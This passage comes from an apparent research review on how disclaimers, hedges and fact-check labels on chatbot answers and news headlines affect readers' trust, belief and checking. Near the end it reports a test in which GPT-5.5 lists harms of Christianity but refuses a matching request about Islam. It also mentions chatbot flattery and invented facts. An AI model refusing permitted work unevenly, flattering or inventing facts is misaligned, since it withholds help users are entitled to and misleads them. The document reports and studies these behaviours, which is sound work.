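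General notices about accuracy have had mixed results. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a chatbot's accurate answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice didn't significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the notice, but excluding them didn't materially change the results.

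The notice slightly lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity (roughly *d* = −0.2). The researchers dismissed the drop because it was smaller than the minimum they had set in advance, but it was larger than the −0.11 that Ibrahim and colleagues count as a real change in perception. Researchers therefore disagree about whether notices affect opinions of a chatbot partly because they disagree about how large an effect must be to matter.

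The most encouraging result for a fixed disclaimer comes from an experiment that measured reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question first on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context.

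Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the logic questions, the reminder seemed to help people choose which advice to follow:

| Logic questions | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Difference | 10 points | 27 points |

The reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (*p* = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on two tasks, so one result at this level could easily be luck, and the reminder did not significantly improve final accuracy. It also didn't help with the jars. When the researchers counted people as following advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, the reminder lowered acceptance of good advice from 80% to 74% and of bad advice from 61% to 53%, but neither drop was significant.

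People who saw the reminder found the advice less helpful but did not rate it as significantly less accurate, even though they seemed to use it more selectively on the logic questions. Opinion and behaviour also did not match in the flattery experiment, but the mismatch there was in the opposite direction.

The study's design may have favoured the disclaimer. Participants had already worked on each question, so when they doubted the chatbot they could fall back on their own answer, which someone asking about an unfamiliar drug usually can't do. But the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice failed even with medical students, who knew the subject. Participants in this study also saw the disclaimer only four times, and its effect might wear off with repetition.

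### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing notices, AI companies were releasing models that rarely produced medical disclaimers, a common kind of notice. The 1% figure for these disclaimers comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked every model 500 commonly searched health questions, three times each, in early 2025. The years in the table are therefore the models' release years, not the years they wrote the answers.

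| Release year | Answers with a medical disclaimer | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Models from five developers |
| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Sharma and colleagues counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", as disclaimers. They did not count advice to see a doctor. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

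The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, and much of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same year, included them in 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of these answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for models from 2025. The second figure looks too low, because Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average across the four models from 2025 is about 10%. Disclaimers had still nearly disappeared from the other three models' answers. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin photographs, 3.1% of the time.

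Later counts used other definitions and found many more caveats. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. Fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor such advice.

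This is consistent with the earlier count. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest caveat in each answer, so a reply containing both "I am not a doctor" and "see your doctor" counted as a referral. Their results therefore can't show how often replies included the "I am not a doctor" disclaimer. They also chose questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms, which call for a referral more often than questions about what a laboratory result means.

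All four models gave more urgent advice when the patient's problem was more urgent. So a referral can contain information about the particular case, unlike "I am not a doctor," which is true of every answer. But the rating system did not measure whether the rest of the medical advice was correct.

In counts from 2026, the share of AI health answers with disclaimers varies widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports health disclaimers in 207 of 250 text answers about low back pain (82.8%) but only 14 of 50 answers about images (28%). ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with images, although each model answered only five image questions. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers.

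Sharma and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's disclaimers on medical images fell close to zero in versions released in late 2024. The studies' results may differ because of the questions, the model version or what the researchers counted. Explicit statements that the chatbot is not a doctor seem to have become much rarer in answers to ordinary health questions, but chatbots in general have not stopped giving medical caveats.

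### What patients may have lost

The experiments suggest that losing this statement has probably changed few beliefs. Most people know that a chatbot is not a doctor, just as the UK participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The German notice about data quality, which contained more information, didn't detectably reduce belief in health information. But this is an inference from other notices, because Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers without testing their effect on patients, and none of the experiments above compared medical answers with and without the statement.

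The old disclaimers were also poorly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* reports almost no linear relationship between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and its potentially harmful answers about urgent eye problems, so a disclaimer from that model was a poor sign of danger.

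Answers about medical images may be a partial exception. Sharma and colleagues found that models gave disclaimers more often on high-risk images, such as mammograms with suspicious features, than on low-risk ones. Removing disclaimers from these answers could take away a useful signal, especially if the model also fails to recommend seeing a doctor.

Some evidence supports telling people to contact a professional. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked simulated voice assistants about medication. The assistants gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful, and sometimes added a warning not to act on it without first talking to a physician. People who heard the warning were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional first.

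These participants may simply have repeated the instruction they had just heard, and nobody checked what they would do at home. But the message gave them a specific, safe next step, which "I am not a doctor" does not. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The evidence better supports adapting the advice than restoring the old disclaimer everywhere.

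## Do unmarked claims become more believable?

A caveat on one claim may also change how readers judge the claims around it. Suppose a chatbot writes that magnesium "probably" won't stop leg cramps and then gives a dose without a hedge. A reader may conclude that the dose is the reliable part. When people believe unmarked claims more because other claims are marked, psychologists call this an implied truth effect.

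### What silence tells a reader

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people communicate things they don't say. In lectures published in 1975, he argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation needs. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The letter says only that the student's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The reader will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know how good he is and would have said so if he were good.

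A missing caveat can work in the same way. Someone who has seen a chatbot hedge one sentence may assume there was no reason to doubt the sentences it didn't hedge.

This reasoning works only if the marking is reliable. The teacher knows the student's work, but fact-checkers have not checked most posts on a social network, and a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding, for example, "I don't mean that he's bad at philosophy". A website could similarly tell its users that nobody has checked the unlabeled posts.

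### The arithmetic of partial marking

Suppose a reader sees 100 claims and knows that 20 are false, so she gives each one an 80% chance of being true. A fact-checker then flags 10 of the false claims and no true ones. Of the 90 unmarked claims, 80 are true, so her confidence in each should rise to 89%. She can't tell which of the 90 are false, so she also becomes more confident in the 10 falsehoods the fact-checker missed.

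Real fact-checkers and chatbots also mark some true claims. Let *q* be the share of claims that are false. As in the earlier formula for hedges, *w* and *r* are the shares of false and true claims that carry a mark. Then:

confidence in an unmarked claim = (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) ÷ [(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + *q*(1 − *w*)]

If the fact-checker also flags 8 of the 80 true claims by mistake, *r* is 0.1 and confidence in an unmarked claim should be 88%. Confidence should rise above 80% whenever *w* is larger than *r*, and stay at 80% if the two are equal, as with random marking.

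Partial marking still helps a reader who knows how thorough it is. In the original example, her average belief in the 20 false claims falls from 80% to 44%, because her belief in the marked half drops to zero while her belief in the unmarked half rises to 89%. Even if the fact-checker finds only one of the 20, the average falls to 77%.

Flags can increase belief in false claims when readers overestimate the fact-checker. Suppose 20% of claims are false and the fact-checker flags one in 20 of those, but readers think it flags half. They will be 89% confident in each unmarked claim, although only 81% of those claims are true. Their average belief in all the false claims, including the flagged ones, will be 84%, compared with 80% without flags. If no true claims are flagged, flags reduce average belief in false claims only when *w* is greater than *q* × *W*, where *w* is the share of false claims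 flagged, *q* is the share of claims that are false, and *W* is the share of false claims readers think are flagged. In this example, the fact-checker would have to flag more than 2 in 20 false claims.

Most people don't reduce their belief in a flagged claim to zero. If a flag lowers belief by *D* points and the lack of one raises it by *U* points, then:

- average belief in false claims falls only if *w* > *U* ÷ (*U* + *D*)
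- the gap between average belief in true claims and in false ones grows by (*w* − *r*) × (*U* + *D*)

So a strong implied truth effect can help readers tell true claims from false ones on average, while making each false claim that goes unmarked more convincing. That may be acceptable for celebrity gossip, but the harm from one wrong drug dose can outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

### "Disputed", "FALSE" and "TRUE"

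Facebook began adding "Disputed" tags to false news stories in December 2016. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how such tags affect belief in untagged stories. They predicted from a mathematical model that a rational reader would believe untagged headlines more, and that marking verified headlines would remove the effect.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, 12 true and 12 invented. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the invented headlines, chosen at random. The rest, a control group, saw no tags.

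On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), false headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw tags on some headlines, false headlines averaged 0.187 with a tag and 0.229 without one. Untagged true headlines also averaged slightly higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530 in the control group. Across true and false headlines, seeing tags on other headlines raised ratings of untagged ones by an estimated 0.011 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.018), about a third as much as a tag lowered them. This implied truth effect was about the same whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics. It is statistically clear but very small, perhaps because many people didn't notice or understand the tags.

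In the second experiment, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. They all read that the fact-checking website Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps. Another saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
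|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a "FALSE" stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a "TRUE" stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people were more willing to share the unstamped headlines, including false ones. This increase was not significantly different from the one a "TRUE" stamp produced in the third group.

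Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect and slightly reversed it, because a missing stamp no longer indicated that a headline was true. With "FALSE" stamps only, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. With both stamps, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, the same 50% as for the headlines overall. Participants' explanations fit this account. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% in the group with both.

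The "FALSE"-only group had read in the instructions that unchecked headlines would have no stamp either. Many people drew the wrong conclusion anyway, which suggests that a website can't easily prevent this mistake with a line of explanation. The "TRUE" stamps also reduced willingness to share unstamped true headlines by almost six points.

Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase average belief in false news if fewer than a third of false headlines have one. Applying the formula above to their results gives a threshold of about 26% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. The threshold may be lower in a real news feed. Half or three-quarters of the false headlines in these experiments were labeled, and people who know that most posts go unchecked may read less into a missing label.

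The larger effects in the second experiment are also on sharing, which depends partly on what people expect their friends to think. The evidence on belief itself is a rise of about one point on a 100-point scale.

### Other experiments on labels

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found no significant sign of the same effect. The study recruited 2,994 people in May 2017, most of whom rated nine headlines, six of them false. Some participants saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on four of the false headlines. The tags reduced belief in the headlines that had them. Without a tag, 29% of people accepted a false headline as accurate, compared with 19% when it was tagged "Disputed" and 16% when it was tagged "Rated false".

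In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 on a four-point scale when others had "Disputed" tags (95% interval −0.07 to 0.11) and by 0.04 when others had "Rated false" tags (−0.05 to 0.16). These estimates are close to the rise of about 0.03 that Pennycook and colleagues found on the same scale, but Clayton and colleagues say they lacked the precision to detect an effect so small. For a rise of 0.03 to be just significant, the interval would have to be about a third as wide, which would take roughly nine times as many participants. The experiment is therefore not evidence for or against an effect of this size.

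The study did find a different side effect. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them, which lowered their belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. Tags on particular headlines did not reduce belief in true headlines, so a general warning seems more likely than tags to make people doubt true information.

Labels that don't indicate whether a claim is true may also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In the survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants believed misleading claims that came with human-made images more often when other images were labelled as AI-generated. One suggested explanation is that people mistook the label for a sign that a claim was false, and so took the lack of a label as a sign that it was true. They may also have been watching for AI images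 and paid less attention to older kinds of deception.

A much larger body of research shows that labels reduce belief in the posts that carry them. Martel and Rand (2023), in the review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, conclude that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, generally across party lines. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that labels worked even on people who distrust fact-checkers. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found that distrust weakened the effect on belief but did not detectably weaken the effect on sharing.

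In these 21 experiments, a high proportion of the false posts had labels. The results are good evidence that a label works where it appears, but they can't show what happens on a website where most false posts are unlabeled.

### Unhedged mistakes in AI answers

A chatbot hedges its own claims, whereas a fact-checker labels claims made by others. Readers learn little about one publisher from a label on another publisher's story. But a hedge reminds them that the chatbot makes mistakes, which could lower their trust in everything else it writes.

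The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a reader assumes that 10% of a chatbot's claims are wrong. After seeing hedges on 10 claims out of 100, he decides that 20 must be wrong and that the chatbot has hedged half of them. That leaves 10 wrong claims among the 90 unhedged ones, so he should now be 89% confident in an unhedged claim, almost the same as the 90% he started with.

Two experiments described earlier allow a rough check, and neither found a significant rise in acceptance of unhedged mistakes. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, people accepted unhedged wrong answers about as often when other answers had impersonal hedges as when no answers were hedged. They accepted them less often when other answers had first-person hedges. Acceptance of unhedged right answers rose by a few points with either kind of hedge. Kim and colleagues do not report significance tests for these comparisons.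 Participants could also search the web, so some may have caught the unhedged mistakes that way.

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty missed some wrong moves. Acceptance of those moves rose from 56% to 62%, but the change was not significant. When the researchers hedged only wrong moves, acceptance of the wrong moves left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%. Those unhedged moves also sounded less confident, at 70 out of 100 compared with 85 when no move had a hedge, although their wording hadn't changed. This looks more like doubt spreading from hedged moves to unhedged ones than like an implied truth effect.

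Both experiments were too small to rule out the effect. Pennycook and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect a rise of about one point in belief, while these experiments had roughly 100 and 42 people per group.

A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether hedging some claims in an AI answer makes the unhedged ones more believable. Such a test would show people the same unhedged mistake, with and without hedges on the claims around it, and measure how much they believed it. The closest study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared ways of showing a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. A single uncertainty rating for the whole output did not increase agreement, and it lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

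The rise in agreement could be an implied truth effect, in which marking individual words makes the rest of the answer seem reliable. But people may also have agreed more because detailed marking made the system seem careful. Measuring agreement with the whole answer can't distinguish between these explanations.

How much readers should infer from a missing hedge depends on the model. For the five open-weight models described earlier, a missing hedge raised the chance that an answer was right only from about 56% to 60%. A reader who assumed that the models hedged 80% of their mistakes would be about 85% confident in the same answers. Most users have no way of knowing what share of its mistakes a model actually hedges.

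The "TRUE" stamps suggest one remedy: a chatbot could mark the claims it has checked against a source as well as the ones it doubts. Readers would then have less reason to assume that an unmarked claim had been checked. But they might also trust correct unmarked claims less, as happened with the headlines. A wrong claim would probably be more convincing with a "checked" mark than without one.

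## Do position, wording and repetition matter?

A company that adds a caveat has to choose where to put it, what form it takes and how often to show it. Safety researchers have studied the same choices for decades with warnings in workplaces and on products.

### From noticing to acting

Wogalter (2002) describes a warning as a message that has to get through several stages. It goes from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label, to people who then have to pay attention to it, understand it, reconcile it with what they already believe, feel motivated and act. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) add that a warning has to catch people's attention and then hold it while they take in the information. In this model, the reader of an AI answer has to notice a caveat, understand it, think it applies to her and act on it.

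A caveat can fail at any of four steps, and the losses at each step multiply. As an invented example, suppose 60% of readers notice a line about checking doses, 80% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to them, and half of those look up the dose. Only 12% of readers end up checking (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). A brighter colour that raised noticing to 90% would raise checking only to 18%.

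*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) put personalised advertisements into a chatbot's answers and added a disclosure modelled on Google's label for sponsored search results. Of the 60 people who could have seen the disclosure, four clicked on it, 27 noticed it but didn't click, and 29 did neither.

Besides their reminder to verify advice, Bo and colleagues tested highlighting the words where a model's uncertainty was highest. Of their three interventions, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it worsened people's opinion of the advice. Readers can easily misinterpret the highlighting because it can reflect uncertainty about whether to use "big" or "large" rather than uncertainty about the fact.

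People who know a product well often assume they don't need to read its warnings. Someone who has asked a chatbot 200 health questions without spotting a mistake has a similar reason to skip the warning that it can make mistakes.

In *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues followed 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension used a second AI model to check each ChatGPT or Claude answer for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded the problems without showing them. In the second, it put a coloured label under each answer and highlighted the suspect words.

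Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their next messages changed little. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, which was not a significant difference. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

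Chat logs would miss any checking that people did elsewhere, but participants reported doing less of all five kinds of checking in the second week. Only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was significant. Some had apparently left the checking to the extension. One said that without it, "I sometimes don't think to check". Another felt more comfortable trusting answers that had no flag, which is the implied truth effect.

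The study had no separate control group, so something other than the flags may have changed between the two weeks. Elangovan and colleagues paid participants to rate the flags, so participants had more reason than ordinary users to look at them. Missed flags are therefore unlikely to explain the weak effect on behaviour.

### Before, during or after the claim

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 18 true and 18 false headlines to 2,683 people and asked them to rate each headline's accuracy. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

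| When the tag appeared | Belief in false headlines a week later, compared with no tags (four-point scale) | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.04 (not significant) | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| During | −0.08 | 8.6% fewer |
| After | −0.12 | 25.3% fewer |

Tags worked better after a headline than before it, even though people who see the tag first have no mistaken belief to give up. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown afterwards works as feedback, because someone who has just guessed that a headline is true is surprised to learn that it's false, and the surprise helps her remember.

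Caveats mostly express doubt, so the figures for false headlines are more relevant. For those headlines, the difference between tags shown during and after reading was not significant. Much of the overall advantage of late tags came from "true" tags, which raised belief in true headlines more when shown after reading. Chatbot users also rarely rate a claim before reaching the caveat, and Brashier and colleagues expect the advantage of late tags to shrink when people scroll without judging what they read.

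An advance warning can work better if it explains the danger. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, gave 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19. Some read a warning about common misleading techniques before the article, and others read a correction after it. The warning and the correction each roughly halved the odds that people would strongly agree with the article's main claim.

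The correction worked slightly better than the warning, with about three percentage points fewer people agreeing. But the two differed in content, so timing may not be the reason. Bruns and colleagues also measured agreement in the same session, whereas people had a week to forget the bare tags. A short delay may help explain why the first-person hedges in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues reduced agreement even though they came at the very start of the answer, since participants had to use them only moments later.

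The order of a correction's parts seems to matter less than having a correction at all. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments comparing corrections that began with the myth and corrections that began with the fact, in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. In the last experiment, format explained at most about 2% of the variation in people's answers, by a standard measure of effect size. The figure was 28% when the comparison included uncorrected myths.

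Putting the fact before the myth worked better in one experiment and worse in another. Myth-first corrections reduced belief in myths more than fact-first ones when the researchers tested people after a delay. In the other experiment, people who read the fact first estimated that 89% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with 77% among those who read the myth first. The figure in the correction was 97%.

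OpenAI's rule allows a qualification either near the relevant part of an answer or at the end, which is roughly consistent with these results. A bare warning in advance is probably the easiest to forget, and there is little sign of a large difference between a caveat beside a claim and one just after it. But the headlines in these studies were short, and a reader may stop before reaching a caveat at the end of a long answer.

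### "Although A, B" and "although B, A"

Order within a sentence is harder to separate from emphasis. These two sentences contain the same facts:

> Although some small trials found fewer cramps, magnesium probably won't help you.

> Although magnesium probably won't help you, some small trials found fewer cramps.

The second sounds more hopeful. *Emphasis at the End* (2021), a piece of writing advice, makes the same point with a sentence about a lawyer who lied and a judge who did not punish him. Most readers take the sentence as a complaint about the judge if the lie is in the "although" clause, and about the lawyer if the judge's leniency is there instead. This is because the main clause gets more emphasis than the subordinate clause.

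This is a judgement about style, not an experimental result. The nearest experimental evidence is Baker and Wagner's *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (1987), which tested how often people spot a false fact in different parts of a sentence. In the first experiment, 32 students listened to sentences such as one describing the liver as "an organ found only in humans". They caught 89% of the false facts in main clauses and 81% in subordinate clauses.

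The main clause always came last, so the students might just have remembered the end of the sentence better. In a second experiment, Baker and Wagner had 63 students read short paragraphs and underline anything false. Some paragraphs joined two clauses with "and", which varied position without making either clause subordinate. The scores leave out errors that students didn't know enough to catch.

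| Where the false fact was | Sentence with a subordinate clause | Two equal clauses joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% caught (subordinate clause) | 78% caught |
| Second | 80% caught (main clause) | 79% caught |

The position of a false fact alone made almost no difference, but putting it in a subordinate clause did. Students later recognised about 90% of the false facts wherever they had appeared, so they had read the subordinate clauses but not questioned them.

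The subordinate clauses in these sentences were all "which" or "who" clauses, sometimes with those words left out, and none began with "although". The students were also looking for errors, not weighing two sides of a case. So the experiments don't show that readers would expect more from magnesium after the second sentence above. But they do suggest that if a chatbot writes "Magnesium, which is safe at any dose, probably won't stop your cramps", the reader may think hard about the cramps and miss the false claim about safety, and a hedge on the main clause doesn't prevent that.

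Researchers testing "although" directly would need to change both where the clause appears and which claim it contains, because in "B, although A" the concession comes last but isn't the main point.

### Pictures, size and standard wording

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants in total, that compared picture warnings with text warnings. Pictures attracted and held attention better, provoked stronger emotions and did more to increase intentions to quit. The experiments rarely measured smoking itself. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) did, in a trial that put labels on 2,149 smokers' packs for four weeks. Of the smokers given picture warnings, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those given text warnings.

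The results for belief are different, as summarized in the title of a later meta-analysis by Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020), *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs*. Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so a picture may work by making that danger hard to ignore. But a caveat on an AI answer is usually meant to tell readers something they don't know, that a particular claim may be wrong, and a more vivid design can't supply that information.

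The disclaimer on American dietary supplements is closer to the disclaimers chatbots use. Labels that make certain kinds of health claim must by law carry a notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence and gave their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory disclaimers on dietary supplements do not reliably communicate the intended issues*. Like "this is not medical advice", the notice describes the legal standing of the text, so a buyer who reads it still doesn't know whether the product works.

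Making a standard notice easier to see may still have some effect. Schneider and Kharlamova's pilot study, *Mind Over Machine* (2025), made ChatGPT's disclaimer about possible errors more prominent. People took longer to respond and did more to monitor and adjust their own work, but neither result shows that they caught more of ChatGPT's mistakes.

### Seeing the same warning every day

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer-security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

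Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, spread their experiment over five working days because a laboratory session shows people many warnings in a short time. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. In a separate experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the private data each app could use. They heeded the warnings substantially less often over the three weeks of the experiment.

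Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in both experiments. Vance and colleagues added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or grow as it appeared. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' university, reports that people heeded the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time.

People who have habituated to a message can also miss new information in it. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Users could likewise miss an urgent warning about a drug interaction if a chatbot put it where it usually says that it can make mistakes.

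People probably ignore the disclaimer under a chatbot's answers more than they ignore security warnings. A security warning often interrupts people and makes them click something, while the disclaimer stays on the screen and requires no action. Daily users also never get the long break that might restore their attention to it. But this is an inference from studies of computer warnings, which measured attention and compliance. They did not test whether people who had stopped looking at a warning also believed more of what they read.

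A hedge inside a sentence may keep its effect better when repeated, because it comes with a different claim each time and people read the two together. Readers may still take no notice of it, as BBC readers did with "an estimated 3.9%".

Redesigning the fixed line every week might win back some attention, but readers would still find the same message. Showing a warning only when there is a reason for it makes more sense, though even these warnings can become routine. Elangovan and colleagues tested an extension that flagged 44% of answers in the second week, often for the same concern several times in a row. Most participants thought the frequency was about right, but they had seen the flags for only a week. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a tool that points out manipulative chatbot replies. In its pilot, users found repeated warnings burdensome and some warnings appeared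 before they had finished reading, so the designers kept one compulsory warning, delayed it and made the rest optional.

### Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them

One small study directly compared disclaimer positions, but it is most useful as an example of how not to measure their effect. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 sets of ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, health and AI. Each passage had a disclaimer at the end in ordinary or bold type, a banner at the top, or no disclaimer. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (no influence at all) to 5 (very strong influence).

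| Disclaimer | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| End, ordinary type | 3.23 |
| End, bold | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

Placement had no significant effect. The first row is a bigger problem. People who saw no disclaimer should have rated its influence 1, but they rated it almost as highly as people who saw a banner. Each person read several passages, so they may have been thinking of disclaimers on the others, or they may have assumed that the question must have a sensible answer. Either way, most of the score doesn't come from the disclaimer on the passage being rated.

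The study was also too small to settle the matter, even if it had asked a better question. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the banner and no disclaimer runs from about −0.24 to +0.52 points. Todkar suggests that users have learned to ignore banners on AI content, partly because the banner scored 3.11 on the AI passages and no disclaimer scored 3.12. But each average is based on only roughly 40 ratings, so a gap of 0.01 is not evidence that users ignore the banner.

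The ratings don't show that disclaimers make people overconfident, despite the subtitle, *How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions*. That idea comes from written comments, including one from a participant who trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. Kim and colleagues raised the same possibility about hedges, and it deserves a proper test. Todkar's participants also rated how likely each passage was to be correct. Comparing those ratings for the same passage with and without a disclaimer would measure its effect on belief without anyone having to guess what had influenced them.

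## Do models put more caveats on one political side?

AI models often respond unequally to matching requests about the left and the right. But the main evaluations grade caveats together with tone, depth and refusals, and none reports how many caveats each side gets.

### An example pair

Phan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 paired prompts, which make matching requests about opposing sides. In one set, they asked it to criticise Christianity, which they class as a right-coded topic in American politics, and then Islam, which they class as left-coded. For Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, including sexual abuse, colonialism and persecution. For Islam, it began "I can't help with a blanket attack on Islam or any religion". It then offered a narrower critique of certain laws and movements, and added that many Muslims are secular, reformist or feminist.

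The answer about Christianity also contained caveats, describing Christians as "obviously diverse" and crediting the religion with inspiring abolitionists. Recording only whether each answer had a caveat would not show that the caveats softened a long list of charges in one answer but replaced much of the list in the other.

One pair is weak evidence, so evaluators run hundreds or thousands of prompts and have another AI model grade the answers.

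### Anthropic's test: grading the two answers together

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

- Even-handedness is whether both answers in a pair are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and evidence.
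- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats, uncertainty or words such as "however".
- Refusals are answers that decline the request.

The grader rates opposing perspectives from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedging), and Anthropic reports the result as a percentage of answers.

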